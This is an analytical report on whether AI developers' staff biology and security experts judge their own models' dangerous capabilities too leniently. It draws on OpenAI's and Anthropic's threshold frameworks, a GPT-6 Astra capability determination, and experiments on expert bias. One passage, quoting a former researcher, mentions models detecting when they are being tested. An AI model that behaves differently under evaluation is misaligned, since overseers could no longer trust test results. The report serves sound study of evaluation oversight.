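# Do AI Developers' Own Biology and Security Experts Judge Their Employer's Models Too Leniently?

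## Who decides whether a model is dangerous, and what biased judgment would mean

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, both companies test whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Software can score some of these tests. But a model's advice on growing a virus may read fluently and still fail in the lab, and usually only someone who has done the work can tell. So the developers employ biologists, chemists and offensive-security specialists (people who break into computer systems, with permission, to find weak points). These staff experts design tests, probe the model and write down what they think the results mean.

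A developer's own experts also work for the company that wants to sell the model. They might judge it less dangerous than an outside expert would because of pressure to release it, their shares in the company, their team's habits, or the sort of person who takes such a job. An outside expert here is someone of comparable skill whom the developer does not employ, though it may pay them for a particular job. No study has measured such an effect among AI developers' staff. Looking for this effect requires knowing where in the process a person's opinion can change the result.

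### The thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance to trigger stronger safeguards. A capability determination is the developer's formal finding on whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each area of risk. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

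| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | A science graduate who has never handled viruses produces a known pathogen because the model explains each failure |
| Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or run the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a human | An experienced virologist designs a new agent that was out of reach without the model |
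| High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | A small gang attacks hundreds of firms at once instead of a handful |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | A user types one instruction, to get into a power company's control network, and the model does the rest |
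| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | A chemistry undergraduate makes an agent that armies have long known about |
| CB-2 | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a novel weapon | A funded group of recent PhDs finishes a project that would have required recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading experts |

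No instrument can measure whether a model meets terms such as "meaningful", "significantly" or "many". The developer also controls the wording. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold, which had previously referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that monitors changes to companies' terms, records that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. In its own change log, Anthropic (2026) described it as a revision meant to track the threat more closely. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

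### One determination from start to finish

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It followed the usual steps to reach those ratings.

OpenAI wrote the thresholds in April 2025. They are based on accounts of possible harm, which its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, approves. Writing the thresholds and approving the accounts both depend entirely on judgment.

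Next, staff chose the tests. OpenAI uses automated tests, each with a cut-off score that it calls an indicative threshold, and more laborious "deep dives" to check them. One kind of deep dive is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and grade what it gives them. A virologist, for example, might spend a day asking for advice on failed experiments and mark each answer. Another is the uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Two groups of students might plan the same harmless laboratory procedure, one with the model and a search engine and the other with only the search engine. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that testers usually run each red-teaming scenario only once because it takes so much human effort. A single expert's grade may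 therefore go unchecked by a second expert.

Choosing the cut-off for a numerical test also requires judgment. In one of Astra's biology tests for Critical, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company set the cut-off at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts, and found the figure difficult to choose. Astra scored 0.40, so a cut-off of 0.35 would have reversed that test's result.

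Next, testers try to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. Giving a model a debugger and several days is stronger elicitation than asking it one question. For the hardest cyber tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access, research tools and up to 64 subagents, helpers that the model can direct in parallel. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound, since more effort might draw out more ability. Experts have to judge when to stop, and one who stops early gets a reassuringly low score even if they interpret every result correctly.

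Refusals also make scores harder to interpret, because developers train models to decline dangerous questions. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate. On a 60-question test of unwritten laboratory know-how, with a cut-off of 80%, Astra scored 63.33% without this adjustment and 90% with it. Of the four tests for High in biology, the adjustment raised the number on which Astra exceeded the cut-off from two to three.

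A model can be graded by comparing its score with a cut-off, which requires no opinion of the model. On 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the cut-off at 31%, roughly the level that one expert in five reaches, and Astra scored 55.78%. Passing the cut-off did not automatically lead to a rating of High. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests whose cut-offs Astra exceeded no longer separate strong models from one another, and it applied High as a precaution.

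In such a precautionary determination, the developer applies a threshold's safeguards without having established that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI had done the same in July 2025 with an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) records that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help novices. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

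The cyber evidence for Astra depended more on people. Staff experts supervised the model while it attacked real software, but they were not allowed to offer it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some production defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from discovering unknown flaws to gaining elevated privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran its own tests, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Applying the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" to these mixed results required someone to decide what counts as hardened and how many systems count as many.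 OpenAI describes the work of SecureBio and Irregular but does not state whether it paid them.

Under OpenAI's procedure, staff compile the automated test results, with notes on how to read them, into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model crossed the threshold, find that it did not, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI says the finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so it does not depend on any single score. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

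The people lower down this chain are ordinary employees who report to managers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Neither side disputes that separate leads are now responsible for biology and cyber, and OpenAI says they report to its head of safety.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before from test results and expert assessments. By 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), "cannot rule out" had become a positive finding. The system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model and its safety tests, followed two days later. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting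 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework itself, so the rules may change.

Anthropic's procedure adds a review by a second internal team. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), one team tested Claude Opus 4 and wrote up its findings, and the second team criticised the write-up. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and the two of them made the decision. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, staff experts also draft a risk report every three to six months, a written argument about how much risk the company's models pose, and the same two executives approve it. Outsiders can comment, and in some circumstances Anthropic must commission an external review, in which an outside body judges the report in writing. Neither company needs an outsider's agreement to reach a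 finding.

### What counts as employer-aligned judgment

Employer-aligned judgment is a difference between how staff and outside experts read the same evidence, in the direction that serves the employer. Suppose a developer wants to release a model, and ten staff virologists and ten outside virologists read the same transcripts and each estimate the probability that the model meets CB-1. If the outsiders average 50% and the staff average 30%, the 20-point gap is employer-aligned judgment, provided it is larger than chance would produce with groups of ten. A single staff expert's estimate of 30% would be very weak evidence of such judgment.

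A gap between the judgments of a developer's staff and those of outside experts does not show which group is closer to the truth. Outsiders may also be biased, for instance if their funding depends on the threat looking serious. Concluding that the staff are too lenient requires independent evidence of what the model can do.

Staff may also judge a model differently from outsiders because they know more. They work with versions of the model that do not refuse requests, and they notice details such as the missing browser defences in Astra's first attack. A milder judgment based on such facts is better informed rather than biased, which is why the definition requires both groups to have the same evidence. This condition is hard to meet in full because transcripts cannot give outsiders the months of experience that staff have had with earlier models.

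Honest scientific disagreement can look like bias. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. A biologist who thinks obtaining materials is harder will find high scores on laboratory questions less alarming, regardless of employer. This disagreement should appear among both company and outside experts, leaving the two groups' averages about equal. But if a developer mostly hires biologists who find such scores less alarming, its experts will be more lenient on average even if each one is honest.

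Employer-aligned judgment is sincere, meaning that the expert would say the same thing to a friend. It differs from deliberate concealment, in which an expert hides a danger, and from overruling, in which specialists conclude that a model crossed the threshold and an executive decides otherwise. Whistleblower protection can help with concealment and overruling, but an expert who sincerely sees no problem has nothing to report. In all three cases, the company can publish the same sentence saying that the model did not reach the threshold, so outside readers can't tell from that sentence which one occurred.

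### Which finding serves the employer

Developers may prefer a finding of "not dangerous" because it speeds release. The opposite finding can slow development and require more compute. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Constantin put the compute overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%.

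A developer can also benefit from finding its model "very dangerous." OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A corporate buyer could take the second statement as support for the first. Such findings also matter politically. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay. Anthropic argues in its policy for outside governance of all frontier developers, and evidence that models are dangerous strengthens that argument.

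This doesn't show that either company slanted a finding, but it does mean that anyone who alleges that experts judged in their employer's favor should say beforehand which result the employer wanted in that case. Otherwise the accuser could take a mild finding as proof that the company wanted to ship the model and a grave one as proof that it wanted attention, and no finding could count against the charge.

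A direct test would need each expert's own estimate, recorded before colleagues and managers had discussed it. Developers rarely publish these estimates. For Astra, OpenAI reported one cut-off per test from its survey of 14 experts, without their separate answers, and did not say how opinion divided among its own specialists or on the Safety Advisory Group. The system card would look the same if a staff biologist had argued for Critical and lost. Outsiders therefore usually have to infer whether staff experts lean towards their employer, by comparing published findings with what other testers found and by looking at fields where researchers have measured how pay changes expert opinion.

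## How release pressure, equity, selection and team culture could shift a judgment

Four things could make an honest staff expert more lenient than an equally skilled outsider. An approaching launch makes the consequences of a false alarm feel more serious. Shares in the company give the expert a financial stake in the launch. Hiring and resignations determine which opinions a team starts with, and the team's habits affect how its members interpret new evidence. Most of the people who have spoken publicly about these pressures at OpenAI and Anthropic were not biologists or security specialists judging a model, so their testimony is decent evidence that the pressures exist but weak evidence of how much they change such experts' judgments.

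### Release pressure

Suppose an expert has read the evidence and puts the probability that the model crossed the threshold at p. She must report "crossed" or "not crossed", and either report can be wrong. If she wrongly reports "crossed", the company delays a launch and builds safeguards it did not need. If she wrongly reports "not crossed", the company may release a dangerous model without them. Call these costs C_false alarm and C_miss. On average, reporting "crossed" costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm and reporting "not crossed" costs p × C_miss, so she should report "crossed" whenever

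p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the expert's line. If an outside expert thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, her line is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A staff expert takes the same view of a miss, but the launch is three weeks away, and a false alarm, which would delay it, seems three times as bad to him as it does to her. His line is therefore 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Even if they agree that the probability is 20%, she reports "crossed" and he reports "not crossed".

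Pressure of this size changes an expert's report only when their belief is between 10% and 25%. At 5% both experts report "not crossed", and at 60% both report "crossed". So if release pressure is affecting judgments, staff and outsiders should disagree about ambiguous models and agree about clear ones. The disagreements should also grow as a launch date nears and shrink when a delay would do the company little harm. A delay does little harm when the company already built the required safeguards for an earlier model, and this is probably what most counteracts release pressure.

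Anthropic has acknowledged that its own rules once gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the company had committed to pausing development if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, partly because of this incentive. Under the formula, if a pause seems thirty times as bad as the outsider's false alarm, the line rises to 30/39, or 77%, so an expert who is 70% sure that the model has crossed will still report "not crossed". The employee who led the rewriting of the rules has described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he also said he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

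Dropping the commitment to pause made it easier to report honestly that a model had crossed a threshold, but it also removed much of that finding's effect. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still came to view the rewritten policy more positively, partly because they had doubted that the company would ever actually pause.

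OpenAI employees have complained mostly about having too little time for safety testing. In a letter to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, US senator Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post article in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, drawing on the same report, notes that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. When Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated framework.

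A short test weakens elicitation, but it doesn't necessarily make testers more lenient. The tester who called the schedule reckless had plainly felt the pressure and had not become more relaxed about the model. These complaints therefore support the concern that elicitation is weak more directly than the concern that testers' judgment favors their employer.

### Equity

Like a launch date, shares can affect where experts draw the line on acceptable risk, but with shares, part of the cost of delay comes out of the experts' own savings. Shares might also change what experts believe about the risk, if people find it easier to believe things that make them richer. If equity matters, experts with large holdings should judge the same evidence more leniently than colleagues with small ones, and the difference should grow before dates on which they can sell.

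Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made public the dates when insiders can sell shares. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), staff, former staff and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83. More shares become available for sale on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and others over the following year. Anyone who had each expert's estimates and shareholdings could check whether findings become more lenient just before those dates.

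According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven co-founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Even at the lower figure, a 5% fall in the share price would cost the average employee around $870,000. A virologist who joined last year probably holds far less than the average. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how staff approach safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such worries on the day of the listing by saying, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

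However, one expert rarely settles a determination, and a single determination may hardly move the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a 21% fall that MarketWatch's columnist linked to the volume of stock coming up for sale. With swings that large, an expert would struggle to see how a single biology report had affected the value of their holding.

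Like their employer, staff who own shares might gain from a finding of danger. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, left two months before any of his shares there became his to keep. He wanted to remove the suspicion that shareholders exaggerate the danger, and said that leaving before then meant he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

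Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepted such shares when he joined Anthropic in November 2025, and described the decision in detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. His job was to help design Claude's character, so he does not decide whether a model meets CB-1, but a staff virologist with shares faces the same choice. He acknowledged that both salary and equity could distort his views, and said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares lose value.

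A reader asked Carlsmith why he would take equity at all, arguing that a person who evaluates a model should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation goes badly. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He said the shares could bias what an employee believes, or the employee could see the danger and still prefer the more profitable outcome. He accepted the shares for the time being, citing the money he could donate, his family's security and the freedom to fund his own work, and said he might give them up later.

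Another Anthropic employee said in the discussion that equity hardly affected their decisions. They could not recall ever thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for steps that would cost it money. A critic replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had reason to be sceptical. Introspection can't settle this, since an expert whose judgment had shifted without their noticing would say the same thing.

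Giving the money away does not remove an employee's interest in the company's success either. The same employee had pledged half of their equity to charity and described a scheme in which Anthropic matches early employees' gifts three to one, on up to half of their holdings. If an early employee gave $5 million of a $10 million holding, charities would receive $20 million including the match. If the share price fell 10% before the transfer, they would receive $2 million less. Colleagues' pledges are worth far more in total and often support similar causes, so an employee who gave up every share would still have most of the charitable reason to want the company to succeed.

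At OpenAI, the risk of losing equity once discouraged people from speaking out after they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising it and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should never have been in its documents.

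Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company apologised, promised not to cancel vested shares and dropped the language from future exit papers. It also released former employees from the ban on criticism unless the ban bound both sides. In June, OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that in July whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers. In his letter of 1 August, Grassley asked for copies of the revised agreements. Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith calls this bad and says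 the company has since abandoned them.

OpenAI's terms controlled what people said after leaving, so they are more relevant to whether former staff hid criticism than to whether staff sincerely judged the models too leniently. Because of these terms, former staff's silence before mid-2024 is poor evidence that they had no complaints. Research on stock options and whistleblowing examines a related problem in other industries, which legal protection for whistleblowers is meant to reduce.

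### Selection

A team can judge a model more leniently than outsiders do even if nobody on the team has changed their mind. Suppose that, before seeing any test results, staff experts think there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous, and outside experts think the chance is 15%. Both groups then see evidence that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not, so each should multiply its odds by three. The staff's odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%, and the outsiders' odds rise from 3:17 to 9:17, or about 35%. Both groups reasoned correctly, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether 5% or 15% was the better starting point.

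If everyone draws the line at 25%, the outsiders report "crossed" and the staff report "not crossed". Release pressure produced the same pair of verdicts by a different mechanism:

| Route | Expert | Probability of "crossed" | Line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release pressure | Outside | 20% | 10% | Crossed |
| Release pressure | Staff | 20% | 25% | Not crossed |
| Selection | Outside | 35% | 25% | Crossed |
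| Selection | Staff | 14% | 25% | Not crossed |

Someone who sees only the experts' verdicts cannot tell whether release pressure or selection shifted them. Someone who also sees the experts' probabilities and where they draw the line can tell, because release pressure leads to differences in where they draw the line, while selection leads to differences in their probabilities. The distinction matters because keeping the launch date from the experts would help with release pressure but not with selection, which calls for hiring different people or bringing in outsiders.

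Experts would also need to write down what they believed before seeing the evidence. A staff expert who starts at 15%, as the outsiders do, and dismisses the results as uninformative will finish at 15%. A colleague who starts at 5% and gives the results their full weight will finish at almost the same figure, 14%. Only the colleague's estimate reflects selection, because only the colleague started lower than the outsiders. Even with a complete set of numbers, an expert who wants a particular verdict can work backwards to a probability that yields it.

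Strong evidence removes most of the effect of selection. If the results were a hundred times more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a safe one, the staff would end up 84% confident that the model was dangerous and the outsiders 95%, and both would report "crossed". A gap caused by selection should therefore exist from an expert's first day in the job, be unrelated to launch dates and narrow as the evidence gets stronger.

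Resignations, like hiring, can shift a team's judgment by changing who is on it. Imagine a team of ten in which eight experts put the danger at 10% and two put it at 40%, for an average of 16%. If the two worried experts resign, the average drops to 10%. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was of this kind, though he was one researcher in a company of thousands. Fortune (2024) reported a broader change at OpenAI, where earlier employees had come from AI research or the safety community but newer recruits often came from product, sales and marketing. That report covers the whole company, and a growing business needs salespeople, so it is weak evidence about who was grading virology answers.

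Before starting work at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that he was substantially more worried than the typical person there about AI systems escaping human control. This is only a small piece of evidence, since he was judging from outside and writing about a different danger from weapons. But it suggests that even at a company with a reputation for caution, the typical view may seem too relaxed to some equally informed people.

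### Team culture

People who work together for months come to share assumptions, get used to the models they test and dislike making trouble for one another.

If a team believes that a less careful company will take the lead whenever theirs slows down, its members will see delay as dangerous, and even an expert who cares only about safety may move the line from 10% to 25%. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's official argument that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. Coxon told Axios that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pressing on. The belief about rivals may be correct, but a biologist has no special ability to judge it, and if the whole team holds it, everyone's line rises.

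Familiarity shifts judgment more slowly. Suppose each of six successive models scores 5 points higher on a virology test than its predecessor. Staff see a small step each time, from a model that has done no known harm. An outsider who last looked before the first of the six sees a rise of 30 points. Coxon said that models' ability to detect when someone is testing them had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This alarmed him, but his remark describes how a warning sign becomes routine. But people who know the earlier models well are also the most likely to notice when a new one does something different.

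Blocking colleagues is also awkward, because an expert who reports "crossed" may be adding a month of work for people they eat lunch with. The Anthropic employee who played down equity thought that social surroundings distort judgment far more, and listed a secure, high-status job, fear of hurting people's feelings and the attraction of being in the know. Others in the discussion accepted that this might be true and argued that staff should guard against both. The employee's view is one person's account of their own mind, so it can't establish which influence is larger.

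Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith also worried that an AI company might be something of an echo chamber. He had heard allegations of groupthink at Anthropic, and of overconfidence about how far it would put safety ahead of commercial interests, but found them hard to assess from outside. As precautions, he had published his main views beforehand and planned to stay in touch with people who disagree. He declined to promise that his opinions would never move towards his colleagues', since his colleagues might be right. For the same reason, evidence that new employees drift towards their team's view could reflect either bias or learning.

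If team culture shifts judgments, staff opinions should cluster more tightly than outsiders' opinions, and more tightly after a meeting than before it. This clustering is a problem when a company treats its staff as a panel. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concerns whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, a different threshold from those for weapons. METR found that the model had scored too high for most of the automated tests to be useful, and that Anthropic had based its determination primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

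Sixteen colleagues provide less information than sixteen strangers. If any two of their answers have a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, the average of all 16 is about as reliable as the average of three independent answers (16 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) ≈ 2.9). Asking more colleagues barely helps, because they share blind spots. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi was dismayed that Anthropic went ahead on the basis of the survey, but agreed that it could release the model under its existing protections.

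An executive who left OpenAI in 2024 said safety culture had taken a back seat to products, according to Windows Central. In April 2025 a former employee told Obsolete that the company's safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. Silos might protect a biologist from groupthink, but they also leave fewer colleagues able to notice a weak determination and object.

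### Why staff might be stricter than outsiders

Many people took these jobs because they fear what AI could do. Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he joined Anthropic hoping to reduce it. In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If staff like these start at 30% and outsiders at 15%, the evidence in the selection example raises their estimates to 56% and 35%, so staff would judge their employer's model more harshly than outsiders would.

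How much this protects a biology determination depends on which risk the person fears. Carlsmith's main worry is AI that escapes human control. Someone can think such an escape is likely and still doubt that a model could guide a novice through growing a virus.

Staff experts also risk their professional reputations. A virologist who clears a model that later helps someone kill thousands of people may never work in the field again. In the release example, if that prospect makes a miss feel three times as bad as well, the weights become 3 and 27 and the line returns to 10%. But the delay is more vivid, because it is immediate and colleagues know who caused it, whereas a missed danger may stay hidden for years, since few people attempt such attacks.

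Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that racing would lead to corner-cutting later. He had little reason to flatter the company, since he had given up his Anthropic shares and was publicly criticising the industry. However, four months is a short time to observe such compromises.

### Thresholds that favour "not crossed"

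A determination can lean towards "not crossed" even if none of these pressures affects anyone. Making and using a biological weapon takes a series of steps, and a threshold that describes the complete weapon requires the model to help with all of them. A company therefore needs evidence on every step to show that a model meets the threshold, but can conclude that it doesn't if the model's help with just one step is missing or in doubt.

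No responsible developer will have someone build a weapon to find out whether its model can help, and every substitute test leaves some doubt. Suppose building the weapon takes six steps, and an expert is 90% sure that the model can handle each one. If her doubts are independent, she is only 53% sure that it can handle all six (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If the company requires 80% confidence before it declares a threshold crossed, she must report "not crossed" even though the model looked dangerous at every step she examined.

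She is right to multiply, since a weapon that needs six steps fails if any one of them fails. Her judgment leans lenient because she requires 80%. Under the outsider's 10% threshold, the same 53% would count as "crossed" by a wide margin. The missing step may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. Perhaps nobody tested it and the model may handle it well, and an attacker could hire someone to do a step the model can't.

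This argument is strongest against wording such as OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, which a model can meet by running the whole engineering process without a human. It is weaker against CB-1, which requires significant help, so a model could fail at one step and still meet it. In cybersecurity, testers can carry out a complete attack on real software without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's staff did when Astra broke into a browser. This may partly explain why OpenAI concluded that the Critical threshold was met in cybersecurity but applied High in biology only as a precaution.

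Developers could add intermediate warning levels for things they can measure, such as how much faster novices finish a laboratory task with the model, or how often an expert has to correct the model. Partial evidence would then count towards stronger safeguards. A company could still set the levels too high, but it would have to do so before seeing the results.

Outside experts who apply the same definition will lean the same way. If ten staff biologists and ten outside biologists all report "not crossed" because nobody has tested one step, there is no employer-aligned judgment, but the model may still be dangerous.

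## Experiments on whether experts favour the side that pays them

Inside a company, the effects of release pressure and selection are hard to tell apart, because the people under pressure also chose to work there. Researchers can separate them with an experiment that gives every expert the same evidence but controls which client each expert believes they are working for. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the client caused the difference, because the experts didn't choose their side. Researchers have run versions of this experiment on forensic psychologists and accountants, and a related one on pollution auditors, but not on AI developers' staff.

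### Forensic experts scoring the same offenders

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. They led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers recruited experienced practitioners by offering a two-day workshop on the tests used in such cases, so unfamiliarity with the tests is a poor explanation for the result.

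Each expert scored four offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defence. The association's *Predicting Sexual Crime* calls the effect dramatic and reports that it was much larger on the more subjective instrument. A subjective instrument might ask how much remorse an offender feels. The assessor has to infer this, so loyalty to a client can bias the answer without the assessor noticing. A more mechanical instrument might ask for the offender's age and number of convictions, which loyalty can hardly change because anyone can copy them from the file.

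The design comes close to the definition of employer-aligned judgment because equally qualified people read the same evidence. However, it compares two opposing sides without a neutral group. If both sides shifted their experts' judgments equally, only half of the gap would be the difference between a hired expert and a neutral one. A developer's staff have an employer influencing their judgment, while outside experts whom the developer doesn't pay may have nobody influencing theirs in the opposite direction. The forensic gap therefore probably overstates the gap between those two groups.

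Courtroom experts also know that they work for a client who is trying to win a case, while most biologists at an AI company would deny that their own job is like that. Murrie told UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* that the findings resembled recent evidence of bias in DNA and fingerprint analysis. This suggests that the problem extends beyond psychology, although DNA and fingerprint analysts also do work for the courts.

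### Learning one's side before reading the evidence

Part of the bias seems to arise while people are reading. In one set of experiments, participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and tried to agree on a settlement. Pairs who learned their roles after reading the case settled more often than pairs who learned them before.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed this work and concluded that people judge fairness in their own favour because they evaluate information selectively. Someone who knows she is the plaintiff before she reads the file notices the driver's mistakes and gives less weight to the motorcyclist's, and asking her to be fair afterwards is too late to correct this. Babcock and Loewenstein also found self-serving judgments of fairness in real negotiations between teachers'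 unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

A staff expert is always like the participants who learned their role first, because he knows whose model it is before he opens the first transcript. But an evaluator is supposed to be accurate, whereas plaintiffs are expected to want to win. The comparison would be closer if the participants' job or pay depended on getting the answer right.

### Paying people to be accurate

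*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments, the first on 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company had paid $200 million for a struggling football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million. The company recorded the whole $212 million difference as goodwill, an asset representing the premium a buyer pays. The auditors had to decide whether to accept this treatment.

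Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying a stake. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. If the role had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The gap is nearly 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest. When the auditors had to produce their own figures for the accounts, the first group again favoured the company, but the difference was not statistically significant.

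This experiment is the closest of these to a comparison between staff and outside experts, because an investor mostly wants to know the truth. The gap is also striking because the auditors were given their role in only a sentence or two on paper, and no client was waiting for an answer. They also had reason to be on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

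The auditors earned nothing extra for accuracy. Moore and colleagues tested accuracy bonuses only in the other two experiments, whose participants were paid volunteers, not auditors. In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent advising each of them. Each agent also wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. The instructions told the agents to be as impartial as they could, and they earned $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by a panel of eight professors.

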